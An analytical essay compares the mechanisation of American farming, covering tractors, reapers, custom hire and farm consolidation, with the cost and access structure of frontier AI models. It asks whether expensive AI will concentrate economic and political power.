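# Will costly frontier AI concentrate power as farm machines concentrated land?

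## The comparison and its terms

Between 1910 and 1960, American farmers replaced their horses and mules with tractors, and farms became fewer and larger. Some writers now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to rearrange firms, workers and countries in a similar way. They argue, roughly, that the best AI systems cost a great deal, so organisations with money will use them first and most. Those organisations would then outcompete everyone else, and their growing wealth would eventually give them control over government.

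Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* gives the most explicit version of the comparison, using the mechanical tomato harvester, an example from a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner. The harvester, developed at the University of California, Davis, was very productive, but it cost so much that only growers with plenty of capital could buy one. By Winner's figures, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. This happened without anyone misusing the machine. Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several suits over AI, expects AI to affect the whole economy in the same way. In this account, capital concentrates, people who lose economic power also lose political power, and a country may keep holding elections while its citizens' rights shrink.

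Others reach much the same conclusion without the farm comparison. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that AI systems, unlike the computers of the 1970s, keep getting bigger and more expensive. It suggests that the few parties able to afford these systems might capture all the economic value they generate, and warns that concentrated power could be the "default path".

### What the tractor replaced

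Mechanisation means replacing human and animal labour on farms with machines such as tractors, harvesters and cotton pickers. The tractor, the simplest of these, pulls the ploughs, planters and mowers that horses used to pull. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* reports more than 24 million horses and mules on American farms in 1910, or three to four per farm. Steam tractors already existed, but they weighed over 30,000 pounds and sank into all but very dry soil. The first gasoline tractors, on sale from 1902, were not much easier to use. Farmers bought tractors in large numbers once makers had made them smaller and cheaper. Ford cut the price of its small Fordson from $625 to $395 in 1922, and a few years later International Harvester brought out the Farmall, which stood high enough off the ground to work between rows of growing corn or cotton.

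Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, report that 3.6% of American farms had a tractor in 1920, 23.1% in 1940 and 72.3% in 1959. The number of farm horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. A mature horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, so the tractor freed land as well as saving labour. Horses and mules, on and off farms, took up 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. Olmstead and Rhode attribute 37% of the growth in farm size over the period to the tractor.

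### What a frontier model is and how people buy it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time, so which models qualify changes every few months. In mid-2026 Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* put OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable at the top, and described both as able to run long coding and research jobs with very little human help. Companies train such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts text and solves problems well. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Salib (2026) writes that training a frontier AI is expensive but asking it a question is cheap.

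People use these models in three main ways. Many subscribe for a fixed fee, and many more use a free tier. Axios reports that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has over 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or roughly one in eighteen. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reposted, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said that when he asked audiences for a show of hands, almost everyone had used the free ChatGPT and almost no one had used GPT-4, the stronger paid model. Software developers and firms more often pay by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. An agent, a model that works through a long task step by step, can use a great many tokens. The third way is to download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are available to anyone, and run it on suitable hardware. By November 2026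 Willison was running one such model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop.

The comparison doesn't quite fit on ownership. A farmer who bought a Fordson tractor owned it and paid Ford nothing more to use it, but almost nobody who uses a frontier model owns one. Paying by the token looks more like custom work, in which a machine owner does field work for other farmers for a fee. AI therefore begins with the arrangement that let small farmers do without their own machines.

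Price also has two meanings. The fixed-capability price is the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance, and it falls quickly. Unvoid's *The AI Trap We're Walking Into*, a newsletter repeating industry figures, has one such price dropping from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to about $0.40. The frontier price is the cost of running whatever model is best at the time, and it can rise while the other falls. The forecast of concentration depends mostly on the frontier price. Karpathy, an AI researcher, wrote *Power to the people* when OpenAI's GPT-4o was a leading model and a billionaire used the same chatbot as everybody else. He warned that this would change once money could buy a dramatically better one, because large organisations could then buy more intelligence and rich families could separate from the rest. Axios describes a market that has moved some way in that direction,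 with different levels of access for free, paid and preview users, and one Anthropic model, Mythos, open only to a small number of trusted organisations, whatever others might pay.

### Makers, users and landowners

"AI will concentrate power" can mean that power goes to the companies that make the tool, to the people and firms that profit from using it, or to the owners of the scarce asset used with it. A scarce asset is an input whose supply is hard to expand, so its owners collect much of the gain from a new tool. In farming, that asset was land. On American farms, the toolmakers were separate from the users and landowners, but those two groups overlapped considerably. Farmers own most of the land they work and rent about two-fifths of it from others.

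Hundreds of firms made or sold tractors in the first two decades of the twentieth century, but White finds that seven dominated the industry by the early 1930s. Economists call this supplier concentration and often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares, which runs from near 0 for many small firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. White's shares for the 1930s give an HHI of about 2,700, of which International Harvester, with 44.3% of the market, accounts for nearly 2,000. Although few firms made tractors, almost a quarter of American farms, more than a million, had one by the end of that decade.

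Use of the land became more concentrated over time through farm consolidation, the shift of farming to fewer, larger farms, whoever owns the land. The US Department of Agriculture's *Farms and Land in Farms 2025 Summary* (2026) reports 1,865,000 farms with an average of 469 acres. Farms with sales of $500,000 or more made up 9.9% of the total and operated 50.1% of the farmland. In *Examining Consolidation in U.S. Agriculture*, Hoppe (2018) names technology as the main cause of the shift over the preceding three decades. He adds that most of the land and output went to larger family farms, so the common belief that corporations took over farming is mostly wrong.

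Land concentration, the shift of land ownership to fewer owners, is a separate process from the shift of farmland to larger farms, because a field can pass from a small farm to a large one without changing owners. USDA notes that growing farms often rent their extra cropland, frequently from retired farmers and their relatives. The rented share of all farmland has stayed between 38% and 43% since 1969, according to USDA's *Farmland Ownership and Tenure*. USDA's *Most of the U.S. Rented Farmland is Owned by Non-Farmers* (2026) reports that just over 2 million landowners, more than the number of farms, rented out 348 million acres in 2024. Landlords who do not farm owned 79% of those acres. Landlords as a group received $34.1 billion in rent and had $12.0 billion in expenses. Through rent, many people who have never farmed for a living have a claim on the income from mechanized farming.

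Income inequality and political power are also distinct from farm consolidation and land concentration. Income inequality is how unevenly earnings are spread across people, and political power is the ability to shape what governments decide. Either can rise or fall while farms grow. A farmer who works 3,000 acres on borrowed money and thin margins has taken part in consolidation but may earn less than a dentist who inherited some of the fields.

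Writers on AI who seem to share one fear are often worried about different people. *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, from the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, is about the makers of AI. In its scenario, two companies dominate the business of building and renting out models, and in the extreme case their owners hold all the power in the world. Butterick's tomato growers are users who could afford the machine when their neighbours could not. Unvoid also worries about users, particularly about who can afford to run AI at scale once basic capability is cheap. These fears conflict more than the writers tend to notice, since the firm using a model loses any dollar that the model-maker keeps.

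### The forecast as a chain

Taken apart, the farm version of the forecast has six links.

1. The tool is costly. What counts is cost relative to the buyer's scale. The threshold size is the smallest scale at which buying a tool costs less than doing without it.
2. Large users adopt first, because they are above the threshold and can borrow more easily.
3. Small users cannot share the tool. Custom work is the obvious way for this link to break.
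4. Output prices fall. The agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described this as a treadmill: early adopters profit, output rises, prices fall, and later farmers must adopt or leave.
5. Adopters take over the scarce asset that the leavers give up. On farms this meant land, bought or rented.
6. Ownership becomes political power.

Each link is a factual claim that could be false even if the others are true. The sections below test the links first against the farm record, then against the AI evidence up to late 2026. They also examine the power of the toolmakers, who can take a share of the gain at any point by raising their prices.

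Even if a link in the comparison fails, AI could still concentrate power in other ways. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe one that works even if AI is cheap. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people on the spot. If AI can record that knowledge and process it centrally, head offices can make decisions that local managers used to make.

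They use a model with a headquarters and two local managers, say of two cafés in a chain, to work out who should own the cafés. Ownership gives a party more bargaining power when they divide the proceeds, and so affects how much effort each puts in beforehand. Central direction of both cafés multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ. The share of that effort's value that a manager could realise alone is α, which lies between 0 and 1. The manager's incentive differs in one term, which is λ/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership, so central ownership is sure to produce more once λ exceeds 1 + 3α. If a manager could realise half the value alone, coordination would have to multiply the value of effort by more than 2.5 to guarantee that central ownership produces more. Any gain from coordination would be enough if the manager could realise none of the value alone.

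This argument assumes that local knowledge can be transferred. If it stays in the manager's head, the same model favours local ownership, as Hayek concluded. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to move this knowledge into databases, and they predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and, possibly, more centralised politics. Their argument does not depend on small firms being unable to afford the tool.

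### How people use the farm comparison

Most people who compare AI to the tractor are making a point about jobs. In *A tractor is a great parallel to AI*, Levels tells software developers that AI will make their work easier and that companies might need 10 or 100 times fewer of them. Levels is unsure whether the work might become more advanced and employ everyone again, but notes that this did not happen in agriculture. In *Hooray, Post-Fordism Is Finally Here*, Computational History presents the same history as good news, since displaced farmers found work on the railroads that carried the larger harvests, but also asks whether the few will control AI.

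The popular versions of the comparison tend to give the tractor too much credit. Levels begins 150 years ago, with 70 to 90% of people in agriculture. But by 1920 agriculture employed only 26% of the American workforce, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Losing Ground* (2021), and fewer than 4% of farms had a tractor. Agriculture's share of the workforce is under 2% today. Tractors and the machines that came with them can explain some of the fall since 1920, but very little of the earlier decline.

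In *The Dark Side of AI*, Penn asks why farmers who became so productive did not become rich. Penn answers that they borrowed heavily for machines (a large John Deere combine costs $900,000 or more), and loan payments, unlike wages, do not shrink in a bad year. Farmers also controlled neither the companies that sold them seed nor the handful that bought their crops. And when farmers grow ten times more wheat, people do not eat ten times more, so the price dropped. Penn, who works in marketing, sees knowledge workers heading the same way, renting AI from companies that can raise the price once the staff are gone, and producing ten times more blog posts for readers who have no more time to read them. Penn gives no income figures for the claim that farmers ended up poorer, but the mechanism is serious. It is also hard to reconcile with Butterick's account, in which the adopters win, because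 Penn thinks they only survive while the suppliers collect the money.

Solmaz, in *The farming analogy for AI doesn't hold up*, rejects the comparison altogether. Land is limited and digital space is not, so software can keep expanding in a way that wheat fields could not. The analogy would work only if farmers had been able to stack continent-sized terraces up to the stratosphere. If Solmaz is right, the fifth link in the chain fails, because the adopters have nothing to take over. Penn's essay contains a possible reply, which is that software may be limitless but the attention of its users is limited. In that case, the owners of search engines and social networks, through which most of that attention passes, would be in roughly the landlord's position.

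## How much farms grew because of the tractor

The average American farm grew from about 140 acres in 1910 to 297 acres in 1960. Almost all of the country's tractors arrived during that period, but so did cars, trucks, combine harvesters and a long rise in city wages, so we can't tell from the dates alone what made farms grow. Olmstead and Rhode attribute 37% of the growth to the tractor, using a calculation short enough to redo by hand.

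### Counting the missing farms

The calculation starts with the hours of work that tractors saved. USDA estimated that they saved American farmers 1.7 billion hours in 1944 compared with 1917–21, 940 million in the field and 760 million in looking after horses and mules. USDA made no comparable estimate for the years after the war, so Olmstead and Rhode made their own. At the 1944 level of labour per acre, farmers would have needed 3.67 billion more hours than they spent on the main field crops of 1959, about 1.55 billion before the harvest and 2.12 billion during it.

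Deciding how much of this to credit to the tractor is awkward, because tractors also pulled and powered the new harvesting machines. Olmstead and Rhode's cautious version gives the tractor three-quarters of the saving before harvest and none of the saving at harvest. With the further hours saved on animal care, this comes to 1.74 billion hours, on top of the 1.7 billion from before 1944. The rest is division:

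1. At 2,000 hours a year per worker, 3.44 billion hours is the work of 1.72 million people.
2. At 1.8 workers per farm, the 1960 average, those people would have staffed about 956,000 more farms.
3. The same farmland split among that many more farms gives an average of 239 acres instead of 297.
4. The difference of 58 acres is 37% of the growth in average farm size since 1910.

Step 2 works only if the number of workers per farm is stable, and it was, at 2.1 in 1910, 1.7 during the Second World War and 1.8 in 1960. Across the states, 1% more male farm workers went with about 1.06% more farms. Step 3 assumes that total farmland would have been the same without tractors. That seems fair, since harvested acreage levelled off around 1920.

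The arithmetic behind the 37% share puts it on the low side, because it assumes that a farm worker put in 2,000 hours a year. The usual figure was between 1,640 and 1,790, so the same saving represents more people. A more generous version credits the tractor with all of the saving before harvest and a quarter of the saving at harvest, which raises the post-1944 figure to 2.65 billion hours. The same steps then give about 1.2 million missing farms and a share of about 44%. Neither version counts the 1.5 billion hours a year that cars and trucks were saving by 1944, so mechanisation as a whole probably explains more of the growth than the tractor does.

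The calculation's weaker assumption is that, without the tractor, 1.72 million more workers would have stayed on farms in 1960, working with horses, even though factories offered better pay. If many of them would have left anyway, farms would have grown even without the tractor, and less of the growth should be attributed to it.

### Tractors and farm size as causes of each other

Farmers with more land had more reason to buy a tractor, and buying one gave them more reason to expand. In surveys of early owners, 44% of the farmers who adopted tractors in North and South Dakota added land afterward, and the average increase was 139 acres. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who called their tractors profitable had expanded, by about 120 acres on average. These surveys can't show whether the same farmers would have expanded with horses, and it is unclear how much of the extra land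 the Illinois farmers bought rather than rented.

To measure both directions at once, Olmstead and Rhode estimated two equations together, using 384 observations (48 states in eight census years from 1920 to 1959):

Scale = a × Tractor + c × X + d × Z

Tractor = b × Scale + e × W + f × Z

*Scale* is the logarithm of cropland harvested per farm. *Tractor* is the logarithm of the ratio of farms with a tractor to farms without one. In 1920 there was one farm with a tractor for every 27 without, and by 1959 there were 2.6 for every one without, so *Tractor* rose by 4.260.

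*Z* contains variables that could affect both farm size and tractor adoption, such as region, year and the share of cropland in grain. *X* and *W* make it possible to separate the effect of tractors on farm size from the effect of farm size on tractor adoption. *W* contains the cost of tractors and gasoline relative to farm wages, which should affect farm size mainly by affecting who buys a tractor. *X* contains land rents relative to wages and the date of a state's settlement, which should affect tractor buying mainly through farm size. Olmstead and Rhode admit that assigning variables to *X* or *W* is a matter of judgement. The assignment would be wrong if, for example, high wages enlarged farms by leading tractor owners to buy bigger tractors, because the equations only include whether a farm has a tractor.

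The estimate for *b* is 0.798, so a state with 10% more cropland per farm had about 8% higher odds of adoption. The estimate for *a* is 0.242, so 10% higher odds of adoption were associated with about 2.4% more cropland per farm. Both estimates are statistically significant.

Together they describe a loop in which tractors enlarge farms and larger farms buy more tractors. Each pass through the loop produces a further change 0.798 × 0.242, or about 19%, as large as the last. The feedback therefore adds roughly a quarter to the original effect and then fades. Forecasts in which the first adopters of AI keep pulling further ahead require a much stronger loop, with each change close to 100% as large as the last.

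Larger farms and the fall in tractor and fuel prices relative to wages explain only about 30% of the rise in the odds of tractor adoption. Cropland per farm rose by 0.425 in logarithms, or about 53%, and 0.798 × 0.425 is 8% of the rise in the odds. Relative prices account for another 22%. Most of the rest is year effects, which capture whatever changed in all states at once, including better tractors and better information about them.

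The equations overpredict the growth in farm size. Multiplying 0.242 by 4.260 gives 1.03, which means that the spread of the tractor should have nearly tripled cropland per farm, but cropland per farm actually rose by 53%.

The year effects in the farm-size equation more than close the gap. They are all negative and mostly become more so as tractors spread, from −0.25 in 1925 to −0.59 in 1940 and −0.84 in 1959. Subtracting 0.84 from 1.03 leaves 0.19, less than half of the true 0.425, but an equation fitted to separate states need not match the national total exactly.

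Taken literally, the 1959 figure means that a 1959 farm would have had less than half the cropland of a 1920 farm in a state with the same tractors, rents and crops. It is hard to name a real force that strong, so 0.242 is probably a poor guide to the national change. The year effects absorb everything common to all states, so the coefficient comes from comparing states in the same year. The gap between two Corn Belt states in 1940 doesn't show how much the average farm grows once both have tractors. The equations are good evidence that causation ran both ways, but the count of missing farms, which doesn't depend on the equations, is a better source for the size of the tractor's contribution.

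### Why horses lasted so long

The tractor also took about forty years to have its full effect, partly because it made horses cheap. As tractors displaced horses, the inflation-adjusted price of a horse fell to less than half its 1915 level by 1925, and feed got cheaper too. A farmer comparing costs in the 1920s could reasonably keep his horses, and historians who later repeated the comparison found little difference in cost between horses and tractors.

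Horse breeders anticipated the spread of the tractor. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one, and find that a lasting 10% fall in that ratio cut the number of colts relative to horses by 7 to 9%. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30% of new investment in farm power in most years. They still supplied 60% of the power in use in 1930 because the old animals kept working, and their average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12 in 1935. Average farm size began to grow quickly only around 1935. Someone looking at farm sizes in 1925 could easily have concluded that the tractor would not change them, so early figures on AI and firm size deserve the same caution.

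### Rising wages as the rival explanation

Kislev and Peterson (1980), in *Relative Prices, Technology, and Farm Size*, attribute farm growth mainly to causes in the cities. In their model, one family works the farm full time without hired hands. Labour and machinery together produce field work such as ploughing and harvesting, measured in units called mechans. Every acre needs a fixed number of mechans, m, so a family that produces M mechans can farm A = M/m acres.

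A farm family compares what it could earn in town with what machinery costs. When town wages rise and the cost of machinery doesn't, some families leave. Those who stay have to earn as much as they would in town, so they buy more machinery, do more fieldwork with the same labor and take over the land of the families that left. Farms grow this way even without new technology.

Rising town wages and cheaper machinery both enlarge farms in this model. Higher wages lower the return to land because field work costs more, whereas cheaper machinery raises that return, and the gain goes to whoever owns the land.

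Between 1930 and 1970, real factory wages roughly doubled, while machine costs, which Kislev and Peterson measured by the fees Kansas farmers paid for custom work, fell by more than a fifth. Wages rose 2.5% a year relative to machine costs, and machinery per worker rose 4.9% a year. The share of that growth in machinery that the price change explains depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in machinery per worker that goes with a 1% change in relative cost. At Kislev and Peterson's estimate of 1.8, prices explain 92% of the growth. Other economists had estimated the elasticity at close to 1, and at that value prices explain about half.

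In their calculation, 1% more machinery per worker produces about 0.32% more field work, so field work per farm grew 1.6% a year, while land per farm grew 2.2%. Together, these steps imply that relative prices explain about 65% of the growth in acres per farm if the elasticity, which is disputed, is 1.8, and about 36% if it is 1. Kislev and Peterson (1991), in *Economies of Scale in Agriculture*, describe a later version of the model as explaining virtually all of the growth between 1930 and 1970.

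These percentages overlap with the tractor's 37%. A family that bought a tractor because hired hands had become expensive, for example, counts towards both. Both accounts rest on the fact that the amount of labour on each farm hardly changed. If labour per farm is fixed, the number of farms rises and falls with the number of farm workers. The accounts disagree about why the workers left.

Kislev and Peterson see the 1970s as a test. Energy prices rose, machinery became expensive relative to labour, and the growth of farms stopped. Their figures are:

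| Year | Wages relative to machine cost (1987 = 100) | Average farm, acres |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 56 | 216 |
| 1959 | 78 | 303 |
| 1969 | 104 | 389 |
| 1974 | 67 | 440 |
| 1978 | 83 | 449 |
| 1982 | 74 | 440 |
| 1987 | 100 | 461 |

Farm size tracks the wage ratio less closely than Kislev and Peterson suggest. The average farm grew by 51 acres between 1969 and 1974, while the ratio fell by more than a third. By 1987 the average farm was 72 acres larger than in 1969, though the ratio was slightly lower. A delay of a few years in farmers' response would explain part of this. The model also fits the two halves of the earlier period badly. From prices, it predicts 138% of the actual growth in machinery per worker from 1930 to 1950, but only 56% from 1950 to 1970. Kislev and Peterson's explanation is that the Depression and the war made farmers postpone adjustments until later.

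Another objection is that the machines had to be invented first. Kislev and Peterson reply that engineers already knew how to build big ones. Manufacturers were making earth-moving equipment far larger than farm tractors in the 1930s, and farmers assembled the earliest four-wheel-drive tractors themselves in the 1950s, before the companies sold any. On this view, manufacturers built bigger machines once farmers wanted them. MacDonald (2012), in *Why Are Farms Getting Larger*, treats rising wages as one possible cause and points out that labour-saving machinery may also have come from general advances in science and engineering. His point seems right for the early tractor. Steam engines could not work between rows of growing corn, however high wages rose, and the year effects in the adoption equation suggest that better design did more than relative prices to spread the tractor. Kislev and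 Peterson are more convincing about the later move from small tractors to big ones.

They also challenge the common belief that farms grew because large farms produce more cheaply. Economists test this by fitting a formula that relates a farm's output to its land, labour, machinery and other inputs. If the exponents add up to 1, doubling every input doubles output. In census data from 1949 to 1987, the exponents added up to roughly 1.3 nearly every time, which would mean doubling every input multiplies output by about 2.5.

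Kislev and Peterson don't believe that large farms have this advantage. The sum stayed near 1.3 both while farms were growing fast and after they had stopped, and such an advantage should have filled the country with giant farms. They suspect that the formula attributes to size the effects of good soil and good managers, which it can't measure. When they adjusted an earlier comparison of developed countries for fixed differences between them, the sum fell from 1.32 to 1.08. Some of the "bonanza farms" of the Red River Valley covered more than 20,000 acres in the late nineteenth century, but their owners sold them off as family-sized farms at the start of the twentieth.

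The forecast about AI depends a good deal on whether machines pushed workers off farms or better wages drew them away. In Kislev and Peterson's account, consolidation was a by-product of people finding better-paid work, though this fits tenants who lost their places to machines much less well. For AI to follow the same pattern, workers would need better-paid jobs to move to, as farm workers had in factories. Without such jobs, firms could still consolidate, but the comparison with farming would be less reassuring.

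### Consolidation after the tractor

By 1969, 81% of American farms had a tractor, so the tractor's arrival can't explain much of what happened later. Farms kept consolidating, although average acreage obscures this. MacDonald shows that the average levelled off in the mid-1970s, partly because of how USDA counts farms. USDA counts any place that sells, or normally could sell, $1,000 of farm products in a year as a farm, and it does not adjust the $1,000 for inflation. The number of farms that sold less than $1,000 rose from 254,000 in 1982 to 689,000 in 2007, partly because USDA got better at finding them.

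A better measure is the midpoint, the farm size at which half of all cropland is on larger farms and half on smaller ones. It rose from 589 acres in 1982 to 1,105 in 2007, while the average showed no trend. In the extreme case of tomatoes, the average grower's acreage fell from 29 to 17 between 1997 and 2007 because the census found thousands of tiny plots, yet the midpoint was 820 acres by 2007.

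MacDonald, Hoppe and Newton (2018), in *Three Decades of Consolidation in U.S. Agriculture*, used confidential census records to track the shift to larger farms. Farms with at least 2,000 acres of cropland held 15% of all cropland in 1987 and 36% in 2012. They also measured each crop's midpoint, the size at which half of the crop's harvested acres are on farms that harvest more of it and half on farms that harvest less. The midpoint rose in 53 of the 55 crops they checked. For corn it rose from 200 acres in 1987 to 685 in 2017 (MacDonald 2020, *Agricultural consolidation has increased the midpoint acreage for most crops since 1987*). After adjusting for prices, farms with at least $1 million in sales produced 31% of the value of farm output in 1991 and 51% in 2015.

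Grazing land, unlike cropland, became less concentrated. Ranches of 10,000 acres or more held 51% of it in 1987 and 44% in 2012. This is a large exception, since permanent pasture and grazing land make up about 45% of American farmland. Cropland continued to consolidate after 2007, but more slowly.

The causes of farm growth since 1980 differ between crops and animals. For crops, MacDonald finds little sign that cost per bushel falls with size beyond about 50 acres, if farmers can rent machines and hire drivers by the hour. Crop farms grew because one family could handle more land. One machine operator could plant more than ten times as many acres in a day in 2005 as in 1970. Planting without ploughing and genetically modified seeds that tolerate weedkiller cut the hours of work further.

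In livestock, larger operations did produce more cheaply, up to a point. Farms that raised 5,000 to 10,000 hogs a year had costs 25 to 30% below those of farms raising 500 to 5,000, but farms raising 20,000 had costs no lower than those raising 5,000 to 10,000. The midpoint for hogs rose from 1,200 in 1987 to 30,000 in 2007. So Kislev and Peterson's doubts about economies of scale hold up fairly well for crops but badly for modern hog farming.

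Farms have continued to become fewer and larger. The United States lost 158,200 farms between 2018 and 2025, about 8% of the total, according to DTN's *US Farm Numbers Drop 8% Since 2018* (2026). Average farm size rose from 444 to 469 acres over the same years, according to Farm Policy News' *Number of U.S. Farms Shrank by 15,000 in 2025* (2026). USDA reports that in 2025 farms with sales of $1 million or more gained 850,000 acres, while every smaller class lost land. The 2025 figures are less certain than usual. The Minnesota radio station KNSI reported that USDA did not run its June survey that year and estimated the figures with a statistical model based on the previous ten years, so they partly project the earlier trend forward.

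### Who owns the land and who makes money

*America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (Lacy, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) uses USDA survey data to show how farms, land and output were divided in 2024. It sorts family farms by gross income, which includes sales and government payments.

| Type of farm | Share of farms | Share of land operated | Share of output value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small family (under $350,000) | 86% | 40% | 17% |
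| Midsize family ($350,000 to $999,999) | 6% | 18% | 18% |
| Large-scale family ($1 million or more) | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| Nonfamily | 3% | 9% | 14% |

The table shows operated land, which USDA defines as the land a farm owns plus the land it rents from others, minus any land it rents out. MacDonald describes large crop operations as renting most of their land, so the doubling of the cropland midpoint is strong evidence of farm consolidation but weak evidence that land ownership became more concentrated.

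The steady share of farmland under rent shows that landlords as a group kept their place, but not whether fewer landlords now own more of the land. Figures on farm size don't show this either. Anyone who uses farming to predict that a few owners will end up with everything needs evidence on who owns the land.

Income follows size more closely. Lacy and colleagues measure the operating profit margin, the share of a farm's gross income left as profit, and call a farm high-risk when its margin is below 10%. In 2024, 71% of all farms were high-risk, as were 82% of small farms whose operators farm for a living but take in less than $150,000. Among family farms with gross income of $5 million or more, 76% had margins of at least 10%. MacDonald found that crop farmers with more acres also earned higher returns on their own capital between 2008 and 2010. Good managers tend to expand their farms,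 so some of the apparent advantage of size probably comes from better management.

Penn argues that farmers borrowed so heavily for machines that the productivity never made them rich. This describes midsize farms better than the largest ones. Large farms borrow more, but their debt is smaller relative to their income. About 78% of large-scale family farms had debt in 2024, and the very large ones with debt owed $3.9 million on average, which was only 0.4 times their gross income for the year. For midsize farms with debt, the ratio was 1.4. More midsize farms also fell into the high-risk group in 2024 than the year before.

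AgWeb's *USDA* reports that 85% of farm households earned most of their income off the farm in 2023. Kislev and Peterson noted that farm families were already earning more from other sources than from farming by the late 1970s. The share of farmers working at least 100 days a year off the farm nearly doubled between 1949 and 1969, when farms were growing fastest. Many families whose farms were too small to support them kept the land and took jobs in town.

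## Machine cost, farm size and hired machines

One common explanation for the decline of small farms is that their owners couldn't afford the machines. It rests on comparing a machine's cost with its savings. A machine costs its owner a fixed amount F every year, mostly interest on the price and loss of value with age, however few acres it works. On every acre, it saves the owner s, which is the cost of working the acre the old way minus the cost of the machine's fuel and driver. A farm of A acres saves sA a year and pays F, so buying makes sense only above a threshold size of F/s acres.

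Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tractor has a fixed cost of $600 a year, and that working an acre costs $5 with horses and $3 with the tractor. Then s is $2 and the threshold is 600/2 = 300 acres. A farmer with 500 acres would gain $400 a year by buying the tractor, while one with 200 acres would lose $200.

### What changes when a neighbour sells the service

Suppose the farmer with 500 acres offers to work his neighbours' fields for $4.50 an acre. A neighbour with 20 acres saves 50 cents an acre, or $10 a year, and a neighbour with 5 acres saves $2.50. Hiring saves money at any farm size, so the threshold no longer applies to the buyer. Paying for a frontier model by the token works the same way.

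The tractor still has to work enough land to cover its $600 cost, but that land no longer has to belong to one farm. The owner clears $1.50 on each acre he works for someone else. A farmer with only 100 acres saves $200 on his own land, so about 267 acres of custom work would cover the other $400. Some farmers well below the threshold can therefore buy a tractor if they have enough customers.

Being able to hire a machine gives larger farmers a reason to put off buying one. A farmer who can hire at $4.50 an acre saves only $1.50 an acre by owning, so he needs 400 acres to justify a tractor, compared with 300 if nobody offered the service. If competition between machine owners pushed the fee down to $3.50, he would need 1,200 acres. Lu, Reardon and Zilberman (2015), in *Supply Chain Design and Adoption of Indivisible Technology*, build a formal model on the difference between using a machine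 and owning one. In its simpler versions, land quality determines whether a farmer uses the machine, and farm size determines only whether he buys or rents it.

### The argument over the reaper

Economists first had this argument about the reaper, a horse-drawn machine that cut standing grain. Obed Hussey patented one in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick another in 1834, but farmers did not buy reapers in large numbers until the mid-1850s. *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016) describes the traditional explanation for the rise in sales, that the Crimean War cut off Russian grain and drove up the price of wheat.

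In 1966 the economist Paul David argued instead that most American farms had been too small to justify buying a reaper. Grain growing then moved to the Midwest, where farms were larger. Railroad building there drew off workers and raised wages faster than the price of reapers, which lowered the acreage at which a reaper was worth buying. David estimated that this threshold was about 21 acres above the average farm's wheat acreage in 1849–53, but only about 5 acres above it over the next four years. With the gap that small, many farms somewhat larger than average were above the threshold.

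David counted only the grain on the buyer's own farm. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, checked this assumption against the McCormick company's sales ledgers. In a random sample, two or more farmers had bought the machine together in 24% of sales in 1854 and 23% in 1859, not counting cases in which the second person had only guaranteed the loan. Other farmers bought a reaper alone and cut their neighbours' grain for pay. An 1849 McCormick advertisement claimed that many buyers had earned back the price in one year this way. Advertisements exaggerate, but farmers' diaries also mention the practice, and the similar job of mowing hay had a going rate of 62½ cents an acre in 1858.

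Olmstead also thought David had set the cost of owning a reaper too low. In 1860 one maker charged $135 in cash or $145 in three payments over six months, which implies an interest rate of 29% a year. Revising two of David's figures raised the threshold by 93%. Olmstead first wrote that it more than doubled, but in *The Diffusion of the Reaper* (1979) he accepted a correction from another economist, Lewis Jones, and kept his conclusion. The higher threshold makes David's account harder to defend, because far fewer farms could then have justified a reaper on their own land. Yet McCormick and his brothers sold more than 5,000 in 1859 alone.

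Olmstead also objected that David treated the reaper of 1833 and the reaper of the 1860s as the same machine. The early ones were heavy and unreliable. Makers kept improving them, for example by adding a mechanism that raked the cut grain off the platform, a job that had needed a second worker. McCormick first made such models in 1861, and by 1864 they were two-thirds of his output. A better machine saves more on each acre, so the threshold would have fallen even if wages had not changed.

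In *Beyond the Threshold*, Olmstead and Rhode (1995) re-examined the question with much more data on the early buyers. Surprisingly many had small farms, and local markets and exchanges for reaping services had developed. David was probably right that rising wages helped to sell reapers, because higher wages increase the saving per acre for both owners and hirers. But the size of the individual farm mattered much less than he thought.

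### Threshold estimates for the tractor

Economists later calculated thresholds for the tractor in the same way, but Olmstead and Rhode doubt the results in their tractor study. Most of the calculations find little difference in cost between the two methods, so the saving per acre, s, is small, and dividing by a small number gives unstable answers. In the example above, cutting the saving from $2 an acre to $1 raises the threshold from 300 acres to 600, and cutting it to 50 cents raises it to 1,200. A small error in the price of feed can therefore change whether half the farms in a county count as too small.

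Larger farms bought tractors first, although economists disagreed about whether tractors or horses had the higher fixed cost. A horse has to eat whether or not it works, so by some calculations tractors reduced fixed costs and small farms should have bought them first.

Farmers also combined tractors and horse teams of various sizes, and each combination had its own break-even point. Speed mattered as well as cost, since two horses might plough an acre more cheaply than a small tractor but not finish the farm before the season ended. Olmstead and Rhode borrow a point from A. V. Chayanov, who studied Russian peasant farms. If a machine lets a family work more land, it can raise the family's income even when each acre costs more to farm than before.

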